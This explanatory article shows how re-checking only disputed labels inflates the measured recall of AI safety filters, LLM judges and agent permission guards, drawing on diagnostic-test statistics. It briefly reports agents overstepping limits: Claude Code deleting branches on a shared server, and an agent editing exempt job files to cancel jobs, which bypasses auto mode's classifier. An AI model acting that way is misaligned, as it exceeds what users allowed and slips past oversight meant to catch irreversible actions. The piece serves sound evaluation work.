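# How ground-truth adjudication can inflate the measured recall of AI safety filters

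## What a safety filter's miss rate measures

A safety filter is software that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or planned actions in order to flag or block any that are harmful. Its recall is the share of truly harmful items that it flags, and its miss rate is the share that it lets through, so the two add up to 100%. Developers measure both by running the filter on items already labeled harmful or harmless, so errors in the labels can make the measurements wrong. Developers often revise labels after seeing the filter's verdicts. Depending on which labels they revise, measured recall can rise without any change to the filter. Statisticians who evaluate medical diagnostic tests have dealt with this problem for decades, and most of their reasoning also applies to safety filters.

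### What safety filters do

A safety classifier sorts text into safe and unsafe within an area of risk. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build one: developers collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples, as defined by a written policy, and train a model on them. The model doesn't see the policy and has to infer it from the labels. Some newer classifiers, including gpt-oss-safeguard, take the policy as input. The AI company Anthropic uses a safety classifier on biology questions to its model Claude Fable 5. When a user asks for help with professional virology, the classifier flags the request and the system sends it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

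An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, instructed to grade text. It is usually used for measurement. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automated grading, often by an LLM, as "increasingly central" to how organisations compare models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a study of safety training, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rule each response safe or unsafe, and based every harmful-response rate it published on those rulings.

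Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on a user's machine, and an agent guard called auto mode checks the riskier ones before they execute. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning side copies of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode is designed to block that command, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the guard is on by default for users on most of Anthropic's subscription plans.

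### The two-by-two table

All of these filters ultimately give a yes-or-no verdict on each item, and each item is either harmful or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose 500 items in a set of 10,000 are truly harmful. The filter flags 400 of those 500 and 190 of the 9,500 harmless items.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 400 (true positives) | 190 (false positives) | 590 |
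| Filter lets through | 100 (false negatives) | 9,310 (true negatives) | 9,410 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Four quantities come straight from the table:

- Recall = true positives / all truly harmful items = 400 / 500 = 80%.
- Miss rate = false negatives / all truly harmful items = 100 / 500 = 20%.
- False-alarm rate = false positives / all truly harmless items = 190 / 9,500 = 2%.
- Prevalence = all truly harmful items / all items = 500 / 10,000 = 5%.

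Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Here it is 97.1% (9,710 out of 10,000), even though the filter misses one harmful item in five. A filter that flagged nothing would score 95%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in models that predict whether an agent's coming actions will break a safety rule. Accuracy held up while recall was weak, because harmless actions dominated the records. The GPT-4o-mini judge shows a milder version. Its developers found that it agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, but it passed 13 of the 112 responses that people had labeled unsafe, a miss rate of 11.6% against the human labels. It flagged one of the 88 responses labeled safe.

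Recall uses only the left-hand column of the table, so doubling the number of harmless items would leave it at 80%. A filter's recall can still change from one setting to another. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 openly available filters on 79,331 prompts. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, missed 19% of the unsafe prompts in categories where harm tends to be explicit and 83% in categories where it tends to be implicit. Its overall recall therefore mostly reflects the mix of unsafe prompts in the test set.

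### A stand-in for the truth

In the invented example, 500 items are harmful by stipulation. With real items, somebody has to decide which ones are harmful, and the procedure for deciding is called the reference standard.

The term "reference standard" comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic tests before they go on sale, and its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as the "best available method" for establishing whether a patient has the condition. The standard may be a single test or a fixed rule for combining several, such as the World Health Organization's criteria for a heart attack. It must classify every patient as either having the condition or not, and it must not use the result of the test being evaluated.

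The best available reference standard can still be wrong. *STARD 2015*, the checklist that medical journals use for studies of test accuracy, reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference standard free of error (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that such standards are rare, so some patients inevitably end up in the wrong group (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021).

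Safety labels are shakier than most medical ones. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six LLM judges the same 300 English queries, most of them requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. The share that a judge rated safe ran from about 13% to 81%. Part of that gap comes from a middle category, "dual-use", into which the strictest judge put most of the queries. Leave that judge out and the range is still 45% to 81%. People do better, though not by as much as one would hope. For *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, human annotators labelled the same 50 responses, and their agreement came to a kappa of 0.56 or 0.69 depending on where the researchers drew the line between categories. (Kappa is 0 when two labellers agree no more than chance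 would produce and 1 when they agree on everything.)

The medical vocabulary maps onto safety filters almost term for term:

| Medicine | Machine learning | For a safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Index test | Classifier or model under test | The filter |
| Target condition | Positive class | Harm, as a policy defines it |
| Reference standard | Ground truth, gold label | The procedure that decides whether an item was truly harmful |
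| Verification | Annotation, labelling | Applying the reference standard to an item |
| Sensitivity | Recall, true-positive rate | Share of truly harmful items that the filter flags |
| 1 − sensitivity | False-negative rate | Miss rate |
| 1 − specificity | False-positive rate | False-alarm rate |
| Positive percent agreement | Often printed as "recall" | Share of items an imperfect reference calls harmful that the filter also flags |

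The last row matters because two tests can agree and both be wrong. When a study compares a new test with something less than a reference standard, the FDA wants the same calculation reported as positive percent agreement, since it no longer measures accuracy. By that rule, much of what filter developers publish as recall is positive percent agreement with a benchmark's labels. The judge's 99 out of 112 is an example, unless one accepts those human labels as the best available method.

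### Why misses are harder to find than false alarms

Users notice a safety filter's false alarms because they ask an ordinary question and get a refusal or a weaker model, but someone who gets harmful help through the filter has no reason to report it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related hand-overs to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. It gave no comparable number for misses and said only that the new classifier would still generally fire on harmful and dual-use content.

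False alarms are easier to find than misses. In the running example, 190 of the 590 flagged items are false alarms, so a reviewer finds about one for every three flagged items read. (This 32% is a share of flagged items, while the 2% false-alarm rate is a share of harmless items.) The 100 misses are among the 9,410 items that the filter let through, so a reviewer who samples those items at random reads about 94 for each miss. A prevalence of 5% is also high for live traffic in most settings. At 0.1%, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, 10,000 items would contain 10 harmful ones, of which the filter would miss 2, and the reviewer would read roughly 4,900 items to find one miss.

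Anthropic measured auto mode's false-alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, but it had only 52 real dangerous actions for measuring the miss rate, because each one required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to catch and label it. With 52 actions, one changed label moves the miss rate by almost two percentage points. The FDA's worked example is about the same size. The test detects 44 of the 51 patients who have the condition, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 86.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.3% to 93.2% that adding healthy patients would not narrow.

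### Where labels can distort recall

Because misses are this scarce, small decisions about labels have large effects on measured recall. These decisions include which items to check, who or what labels them, and which labels to revisit afterwards.

Checking is expensive, so reviewers tend to look at what the filter flagged, where the complaints and the obvious cases are. Medical researchers call this partial verification, and Pavlou and colleagues note that sensitivity is overestimated when only patients who test positive are checked against the reference standard. In the extreme case, reviewers who examine only the table's 590 flagged items will confirm 400 harmful ones, find no misses, and measure a recall of 100%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends validating LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample, which means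 people check at least some of the unflagged items.

Measured recall depends on who or what labels the items, even if every item gets a label. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, some prompts count as unsafe because someone wrote them as attacks, some because human annotators judged them unsafe, and most because an automatic toxicity score exceeded 0.5. Raising that cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the measured recall of the best filter, Qwen Guard, from 71% to 92%. The filter itself hadn't changed, but the higher cut-off relabelled the milder prompts as safe, and those were the ones it tended to miss. The ranking of the leading filters stayed the same, so a comparison between filters can be more reliable than the individual percentages.

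Labels may also be wrong on the same items as the filter. A hurried annotator can overlook the same oblique request that the classifier missed. Such a shared miss, a harmful item that both treat as harmless, counts as a correct pass. If annotators overlooked 50 of the filter's 100 misses in the running example and made no other mistakes, measured recall would be 400 out of 450, or 89%.

An item's first-pass label is the one it carries before any re-examination, and adjudication is the further review that settles its final label. There are good reasons to adjudicate. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open filter, judges 77% of the filter's apparent misses to be mislabelled, with the benchmark calling harmless jokes and paraphrase exercises harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another filter, argues that a notable portion of its false alarms were defensible flags on items the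 benchmark had wrongly labelled harmless. Both papers may be right about the items they examined, but both corrections favour the filter. Corrections to a filter's apparent errors almost always do, because a second look at an apparent miss either confirms it or removes it. A review confined to disagreements between the filter and the first-pass label, a practice known in medicine as discrepant resolution, leaves out any item that both passed as harmless.

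## Why re-checking only the disputed labels raises recall

Discrepant resolution raises recall however good or bad the review is, even if the developer only fixes labels that are wrong. This is because the disputed labels include every labelling error that counts against the filter and none of the errors that count in its favour.

### The procedure

The FDA's guidance sets out the simplest version for a new diagnostic test. For a safety filter it goes as follows.

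1. The developer runs the filter on every item and compares the verdicts with the first-pass labels. This sorts the items into four groups: *a* items flagged and labelled harmful, *b* items flagged but labelled harmless, *c* items let through but labelled harmful, and *d* items let through and labelled harmless.
2. The developer computes recall from the first-pass labels, which gives *a* / (*a* + *c*).
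3. A reviewer re-examines the *b* and *c* items. Nobody reopens *a* or *d*, on the assumption that a filter and a label that agree must both be right.
4. The developer replaces the disputed labels with the reviewer's decisions and computes recall again.

Re-checking only the disputed labels is appealing because it saves work. The filter and the label agree on most items, so the reviewer reads a few hundred instead of ten thousand, and those few hundred seem to contain the errors.

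### No reviewer can lower the score

Suppose the reviewer decides that *x* of the *b* items are harmful after all, and that *y* of the *c* items are harmless. Measured recall becomes

(*a* + *x*) / (*a* + *x* + *c* − *y*).

When a reviewer re-checks only the items where the filter and the first-pass label disagree, relabeling a flagged item as harmful adds a catch, and relabeling an unflagged item as harmless removes a miss. The reviewer cannot remove a catch or add a miss, because that would require changing a label that agreed with the filter. If there were some catches and some misses to begin with, recall therefore rises unless the reviewer upholds every first-pass label.

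This argument holds even if the reviewer is incompetent or doesn't read the items. The FDA notes that replacing the reviewer with a coin flip would also improve the apparent agreement between a test and its comparator.

The measured false-alarm rate also improves. It goes from *b* / (*b* + *d*) to (*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *x* + *d* + *y*), which cannot be larger. A developer who reports both numbers after this kind of review may therefore take the lower false-alarm rate as confirmation that the gain in recall is real.

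### Even a perfect reviewer overshoots

Now suppose that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Let *T* be the number of truly harmful items that the filter flags and *M* the number that it misses, so that true recall is *T* / (*T* + *M*). The review puts every disputed label right, but two kinds of error survive among the items nobody reopened. There are *s* shared misses, and there are also *f* shared false alarms, harmless items that both filter and label treat as harmful. Recall after the review is

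(*T* + *f*) / (*T* + *f* + *M* − *s*).

With *f* and *s* both at zero this is true recall. Every shared miss takes one item out of the misses, and every shared false alarm adds one to the catches, so either kind of error pushes the result above the truth. Perfect review of all the disputes therefore gives a figure that is at or above true recall, never below it. (An imperfect reviewer can still leave it below, simply by upholding labels that are wrong.)

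### The running example, cell by cell

In the running example the filter flags 400 of 500 harmful items and 190 of 9,500 harmless ones. Suppose the first-pass labels mark 80% of the harmful items as harmful, and wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful too. Suppose also that filter and labels err independently, so that the labels are no more likely to be wrong on an item the filter got wrong than on any other. To the nearest whole item, the 10,000 then divide like this:

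| Filter | First-pass label | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Harmful | 320 | 2 | 322 |
| Flags | Harmless | 80 | 188 | 268 |
| Lets through | Harmful | 80 | 93 | 173 |
| Lets through | Harmless | 20 | 9,217 | 9,237 |
| Total | | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The developer sees only the right-hand column. Measured recall is 322 / (322 + 173), or 65%, compared with a true recall of 80%. There are 441 disputes to review, and measured recall after the review depends on who reviews them.

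| Labels used | Flagged, harmful | Flagged, harmless | Let through, harmful | Let through, harmless | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass labels | 322 | 268 | 173 | 9,237 | 65% |
| After a perfect reviewer | 402 | 188 | 80 | 9,330 | 83% |
| After a coin flip | 456 | 134 | 86.5 | 9,323.5 | 84% |
| After a reviewer who always sides with the filter | 590 | 0 | 0 | 9,410 | 100% |
| The truth | 400 | 190 | 100 | 9,310 | 80% |

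The perfect reviewer finds 80 new catches and removes 93 false misses. Almost all the remaining error comes from the 20 shared misses, with a tiny contribution from the 2 shared false alarms. The coin flip gets half of the 441 disputes wrong, yet its recall is within a point of the perfect reviewer's, so a plausible result is no evidence that the review was accurate.

Assuming that the filter and the labels err independently is generous. Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 harmful items the filter misses are also mislabeled as harmless, while the labels still mark 400 of the 500 harmful items correctly and still mark 95 harmless ones as harmful.

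| Filter | First-pass label | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Harmful | 360 | 2 | 362 |
| Flags | Harmless | 40 | 188 | 228 |
| Lets through | Harmful | 40 | 93 | 133 |
| Lets through | Harmless | 60 | 9,217 | 9,277 |
| Total | | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Recall on the first-pass labels is 362 / 495, or 73%. After a reviewer re-checks the disputed labels and judges every one correctly, measured recall is 402 / (402 + 40), or 91%. The reported miss rate is then 9%, but the real one is 20%.

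Re-checking disputed labels changes measured recall more when harmful items are rarer. Suppose only 100 of 100,000 items are harmful, and the filter, the labels and the independent errors are as before. About 979 of the items that the filter let through are harmless but labelled harmful, far outnumbering the 16 real misses that the labels caught. Measured recall is 84 / 1,079, or 8%. Perfect review of the disputed labels raises it to 100 / 116, or 86%. But 20 of those 100 apparent catches are harmless items that both the filter and the labels marked as harmful, a kind of error that hardly mattered when 5% of the items were harmful. A developer who sees recall rise from 8% to 86% has good reason to think that the review fixed the measurement. The new figure is much more accurate, but it is still six points too high.

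### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Medical researchers argued about this in the 1990s, mostly over tests for *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a common sexually transmitted infection. Laboratories had long judged other tests against cell culture, in which a technician tries to grow the organism from the patient's specimen. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention guidelines *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* (Johnson, Newhall and colleagues, 2002) describe culture as highly specific when the laboratory uses the right stain, but relatively insensitive. Newer nucleic acid amplification tests, which copy the organism's genetic material and can give a positive signal from a single copy, found infections that culture missed. Each of those infections counted as a false alarm when the new tests were scored against culture.

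Evaluators responded by retesting the specimens that were positive on the new test but negative on culture, and counting the patient as infected if the retest was positive. In *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, published in *The Lancet*, Hadgu (1996) objected that this method biases estimates of sensitivity and specificity upwards, even if a perfect test settles the disputes. Hadgu argued that nobody should evaluate a diagnostic test this way.

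Green and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, compared the bias after retesting with the bias from using culture alone, under conditions realistic for chlamydia. For specificity, the bias after retesting was small and generally smaller than the bias from culture alone. For sensitivity, which method was less biased depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly less.

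The running example reproduces the effect of this small difference. The chlamydia evaluators reopened only one of the two disputed groups, the new test's apparent false alarms. For the filter with independent errors, that means reviewing the 268 flagged items labelled harmless and leaving the 173 apparent misses alone. A perfect reviewer finds 80 more catches, and recall comes to 402 / (402 + 173), or 70%. This is ten points below the true 80%, because 93 of the 173 apparent misses are harmless items with wrong labels. If the first-pass labels never marked a harmless item as harmful, those 93 would disappear and the same review would give 400 / 480, or 83%, which is too high. The unrevised figure would be 320 / 400, exactly 80%, so the developer would have done better to review nothing.

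So one percentage point of labelling error moves the one-sided estimate by 13 points and reverses the direction of its error. The false-alarm rate is affected far less. In the running example, it is 2.8% on the first-pass labels and 2.0% after the one-sided review, which matches the true rate to one decimal place.

Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the reassurance about specificity. Using a typical example from the published literature, Hadgu argued that the overestimates of both specificity and sensitivity could be large enough to matter clinically. Hadgu also objected on principle that the test under evaluation should have no part in determining who has the disease.

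Green and colleagues and Hadgu were partly arguing about different things. Green and colleagues were right that the size and even the direction of the error depend on the first-pass labels, and that culture alone could be worse. Hadgu's principle doesn't depend on the size of the error. In every version of the procedure, the new test's result determines which patients are retested, and so helps determine who counts as infected.

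Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) showed algebraically in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that either the unrevised estimate of sensitivity or the resolved one can be closer to the truth, and that the disputed cases alone cannot show which. (Garrett and Stephenson worked at Becton Dickinson, which made amplification tests.) Errors in the reference can bias the unrevised estimate in either direction or cancel out, while resolution always gives a higher figure. An unbiased estimate has to account for four kinds of reference error: missed and false infections among the new test's positives, and missed and false infections among its negatives. Reviewing every dispute reveals only the missed infections among the positives and the false infections among the negatives.

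### The FDA's rule

The FDA's nonbinding 2007 guidance describes discrepant resolution as "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect comparator. It advises manufacturers not to use labels altered by discrepant resolution to estimate sensitivity, specificity or agreement, and not to present the revised two-by-two table in their final analysis.

Its worked example is the test that detects 44 of 51 ill patients. On an older, imperfect test, 44 patients are positive, and the new test agrees on 40 of them, so positive agreement is 40 / 44, or 90.9%. The tests disagree on nine patients. A reference standard shows that all five who were positive only on the new test are ill, and that three of the four who were positive only on the old one are healthy. The revised table gives 45 / 46, or 97.8%, which is further from the true sensitivity of 86.3% than the original estimate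 was. The new test missed seven ill patients, but the old test also missed six of them, so retesting only the disagreements could reveal just one of the seven.

The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disputed cases alone, even when a reference standard settles them. An unbiased estimate requires applying a reference standard to the disputed cases and to at least some of the cases on which the tests agree. A random sample of the agreed cases is enough if the calculation accounts for the sampling.

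Manufacturers may still investigate cases where the two tests disagree, and the FDA suggests listing the results separately. The list can show which test was right more often (eight times to one in the example), but not how much the tests differ among patients in general.

Some studies report the results of re-checking but keep their original figures for sensitivity and specificity. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, on a test for infected joints, did this after running further genetic tests on the disputed specimens that had enough material left. Others still recalculate. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that overall positive agreement "improved to 95.3%" after resolution testing of 62 disputed results, 34 of which stayed unresolved. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*,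 an evaluation in Chinese hospitals, gives the sensitivity of a urine test for chlamydia as 100% after discrepant resolution. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a systematic review of chlamydia and gonorrhoea testing, warns that recent studies of vaginal swabs may have overestimated performance because of discrepant resolution.

### FAR.AI's audit of its automated evaluator

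AI developers have adopted the same procedure, generally without the medical name. The research organisation FAR.AI tests whether people can trick leading AI models into giving harmful help, and it needs an automated evaluator to decide which responses are harmful. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe how they checked this evaluator. It uses an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, to give each response three scores, and flags the response only if all three reach their thresholds.

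Five members of FAR.AI's own testing team labelled 600 responses, after labelling ten together to agree on how to apply the instructions. A second person also labelled a fifth of the sample, and agreement was good (kappa of 0.80). Measured against the first-pass labels, the evaluator missed 74 of 260 harmful responses (28.5%) and flagged 10 of 340 harmless ones.

The team then relabelled the 84 responses on which evaluator and label disagreed. Reviewers saw the request and the response, but not the evaluator's verdict, the original label, or which kind of error was in question. Of the 74 apparent misses, they confirmed 58 and reclassified 16 as harmless. Of the 10 apparent false alarms, they confirmed 8 and found 2 to be harmful. The miss rate fell to 58 / 246, or 23.6%. The main text reports this figure and calls the revised labels "adjudicated ground truth". The appendix also gives the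 earlier figures.

Nobody reopened the other 516 responses. Evaluator and label agreed that 186 of them were harmful and 330 harmless. If 5% of the 330 were in fact harmful, there would be about 16.5 shared misses, and putting them back would undo the whole improvement:

| Labels used | Flagged, harmful | Flagged, harmless | Let through, harmful | Let through, harmless | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
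| First-pass labels | 186 | 10 | 74 | 330 | 28.5% |
| After blind relabelling | 188 | 8 | 58 | 346 | 23.6% |
| After blind relabelling, if 5% of the 330 were harmful | 188 | 8 | 74.5 | 329.5 | 28.4% |

No one has re-checked the 330 agreed negatives, so we don't know whether 5% of them are wrong. The reviewers overturned 18 of the 84 disputed labels (21%), but disputed items are presumably harder than the rest. Of the agreed negatives, 193 came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which hardly ever gave harmful help in this sample. If all 193 of those labels are right, about 12% of the other 137 would have to be wrong to reach 5% overall. That seems high for labels of this quality, but it is possible.

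What does follow is a lower limit. If the blind reviewers were right about all 84 disputes, the evaluator missed at least 23.6% of the harmful responses in the sample, because shared misses and shared false alarms can only raise the figure. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator misses a good many harmful responses, and argue that this does not change how the models compare with one another. Nothing in the relabelling contradicts that. (For two of the four models they also balanced the sample by the evaluator's own verdict, so neither percentage need match the miss rate across all the responses FAR.AI collected.)

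### A medical labelling agent

The practice has also returned to medicine in the evaluation of AI. RadOnc-GPT is an LLM agent that reads the records of radiotherapy patients at the Mayo Clinic and labels their outcomes. Holmes, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *RadOnc-GPT*, compared its labels with those of physicians or trained abstractors for 395 patients. The labels recorded whether a patient's cancer had come back and, in one group, whether radiation had killed bone in the jaw. The agent's label differed from the existing one for 48 patients. One oncologist per patient group reviewed these disagreements. The oncologists judged the existing label wrong for 30 patients and the agent wrong for 13. They could not decide on the other 5, which the study dropped.

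Recall rose from 113/122 (92.6%) to 131/135 (97.0%). Most of the change came from the jaw patients, where re-checking turned 18 of the agent's apparent false alarms into catches and eliminated all four apparent misses. The 347 patients on whom the agent and the label agreed kept their labels. Both had marked 234 of these patients as negative, and if seven of them were overlooked cases, recall would fall back below 92.6%.

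Holmes and colleagues treat the 30 label errors as a finding in its own right, which is reasonable because hospitals can use an agent that finds mistakes in their records. But as a measurement of the agent, this audit is weaker than FAR.AI's. The oncologists were independent of the original labelling, but Holmes and colleagues say that reading the agent's reasoning helped the oncologists decide, so their review was hardly blind. The error counts are also inconsistent, with 13 errors attributed to the agent in the text but 18 in the final table (14 false alarms and 4 misses).

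### When the revised figure is nearer the truth

Developers still have reason to correct bad labels, which are often found in safety benchmarks and can make a good filter look poor. Hawkins and colleagues cite a hypothetical example in which a test with a true sensitivity of 98% appears to have a sensitivity of 67.1%. If HaloGuard's developers are even roughly right about its mislabelled misses, the unrevised miss rate was badly off, and a revised rate could well be closer to the truth despite its bias.

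The invented examples show that it can go either way. Each assumes that a perfect reviewer settles every dispute. The last row applies that assumption to numbers that Hawkins and colleagues made up to illustrate a better method, which also samples the agreed cases.

| Example | Misses that are shared | Recall before review | Recall after review | True recall | Nearer the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
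| Running example, independent errors | 20 of 100 | 65% | 83% | 80% | After |
| Running example, correlated errors | 60 of 100 | 73% | 91% | 80% | Before |
| FDA | 6 of 7 | 91% | 98% | 86% | Before |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 60 of 90 | 90% | 99% | 96% | After |

Whether the review makes measured recall more accurate depends mainly on two quantities. Harmless items wrongly labelled harmful lower the unrevised figure, because the filter rightly lets most of them through and these are counted as misses. Shared misses raise the revised figure. In the running example, the two errors are about equal when 50 of the 100 misses are shared: recall is 71% before review and 89% after it, each about nine points from the true value. The review improves the estimate if fewer misses are shared and worsens it if more are. A developer who has finished all 441 disputes knows about the 93 wrongly labelled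 harmless items but not how many misses are shared, and so can't tell whether the review improved the estimate.

### What blinding leaves unsolved

Blind review removes a bias. A reviewer who knows that the filter let an item through, and wants the filter to do well, can find a reason to call a borderline item harmless. FAR.AI's reviewers could not have favoured the evaluator in this way, and their decisions show no sign of carelessness. They upheld 66 of the 84 labels. Their decisions lowered the miss rate to 23.6%, whereas deciding each label by coin flip would have lowered it to about 16%.

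But blinding affects only how the reviewer judges an item, not which items the reviewer sees. The evaluator's verdicts had already determined which 84 items would be re-checked, and the proof that recall cannot fall does not depend on what the reviewer knows.

Even honest mistakes therefore count in the filter's favour. A kappa of 0.80 on a sample like FAR.AI's corresponds to roughly one disagreement in ten between two careful labellers. Suppose that all 84 disputed labels had been correct, and that the blind reviewers had slipped on one in ten of them at random. They would have removed about seven genuine misses and added one false catch, and the miss rate would have dropped from 28.5% to about 26.3% through reviewer error alone. The same rate of slips among the 330 agreed negatives would have produced some 33 new apparent misses, if anyone had relabelled them. The reviewers overturned twice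 as many disputed labels as such slips would explain, so some of the corrections were probably real, but we can't tell the real corrections from the slips by the size of the drop.

Blinding also doesn't help when a reviewer shares the filter's weaknesses. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods*, a review of tests for stomach infections, found four studies that had settled disputes with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the same DNA-copying technique that the new test used. The review did not accept these PCR checks as independent and expected them to favour the new test. They generally did when the new test was positive and the older methods were negative, but when the new test was negative and the older methods were positive, they more often agreed with the older methods. Blinding could not remove any bias from the shared technique, because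 a PCR result already doesn't depend on knowing which test gave which answer. An LLM that settles disputes between a similar LLM and a human label has much the same problem.

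## Deciding what counts as a miss

A developer can change a filter's miss rate without relabelling anything, by changing which items count and what counts as letting one through. The developer has to choose the harm policy, the filter's threshold, the unit of counting, which part of the system to test, and how to treat items or verdicts that don't fit a yes-or-no table. Each choice has several defensible answers. A developer who chooses after seeing the filter's verdicts can easily end up with the answers that make the filter look better, so the choices should come before the labelling.

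### The policy and the threshold

Whether an item counts as harmful depends on the policy, and policies change. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 22 decision models, which answer questions with probabilities instead of text, as guards for programming agents. The guard checks each action against rules about, for example, permanently deleting data or reading credentials. Beno labelled the test actions against 28 of the product's 67 rule templates as of October 2026. The resulting miss rates don't apply to the other 39 rules, or to later wordings of the same 28.

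Adding a category of harm to the policy adds items to the denominator of recall, and filters handle some categories much worse than others. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters against the safety policies of real platforms and reports, under Instagram's policy, an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.) The filter in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) accepts a different choice of categories and threshold with each request, so it has no single miss rate.

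Changing the threshold moves items between caught and missed without changing the denominator. Beno fixed it at 0.5 before running any model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how choosing it after seeing the results can raise a score. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the user decides whether controversial text counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The largest version has a headline average F1 of 90.0 out of 100 on seven sets of English prompts, but that average uses whichever mode scored better on each set. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the best rival's 87.0. The report discloses the method in a note, but a user has to choose a mode without knowing which will suit the next batch of prompts.

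### Prompts, actions and sessions

Suppose users send 100 harmful prompts to a chatbot and it refuses 90 of them. A filter that checks prompts has 100 harmful items to catch, while one that checks responses has only 10, because the refusals are harmless.

Evaluators of agents also have to choose whether to count misses per action or per session. If an agent attempts the same forbidden deletion four times, and the guard blocks it three times and then lets it through, the miss rate is 25% per action and 100% per session. Some evaluations use neither unit. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) cuts 157 recorded sessions at 211 points of danger and judges only the agent's next step at each.

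Beno's results on 2,643 synthetic actions show how much error rates can depend on whether they are counted per rule or per action. Given one-sentence rule definitions, the eight best models missed 10–15% of rule violations. But an action that breaks two rules is caught if the model flags either violation, so seven leading models missed only 2.6–7.3% of hazardous actions. Counting per action raises the false alarm rate instead. A model called Jev 1.14 raised a false alarm on 2.5% of the rule checks that should have been negative, but it interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions (31%) because each action was checked against 23 rules.

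Radiologists have the same choice between counting patients and counting lesions. *Detection of cerebral aneurysms using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, calculated specificity only per patient, because the number of aneurysm-free places in a brain is arbitrary. The number of harmless steps in an agent's session is nearly as arbitrary, since it depends on how finely the software divides the work.

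### Which part of the system

Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026. They built a benchmark for it, AmPermBench, with 128 routine maintenance requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how directly they are worded, how precisely they identify the targets, and whether a mistake would affect shared systems. Each has a reference answer listing what the agent may change and what it must leave alone.

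The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and an LLM judge compared each with the reference answer. Of these, 93 did not go through auto mode's classifier because they were edits to files inside the project folder, which Claude Code allows without a check on the grounds that version control makes them easy to review. In AmPermBench, though, some of those files recorded the state of jobs and services. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it could edit the job list instead, bypassing the classifier that might have blocked the command.

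| Part of the system measured | Unsafe actions allowed | Miss rate | Safe actions blocked | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole permission system (253 actions) | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |
| Classifier only (160 actions) | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
| Exempt file edits (93 actions) | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 | 0% |

The wider boundary makes the miss rate worse and the false-alarm rate better, because the system allows every exempt edit, harmful or not. Someone deciding whether to trust auto mode needs the first row, and someone retraining the classifier needs the second. The first row depends heavily on the kind of work, however. A project that keeps no live state in its files would have few dangerous edits to miss. (Anthropic's own miss rate for auto mode, 17%, comes from a very different set of actions.)

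The exemption was still in place after that test. *Shall We Approve?*, an October 2026 study, notes that permitted edits in the working folder skip the classifier. According to Anthropic, users can also add their own rules for which actions to allow automatically, so two people running the same version can have different end-to-end miss rates.

### Borderline items and missing verdicts

Some items have no settled label. Suppose 100 of the 9,500 harmless items in the running example are really borderline, and the filter flags 40 of them.

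| Borderline items count as | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
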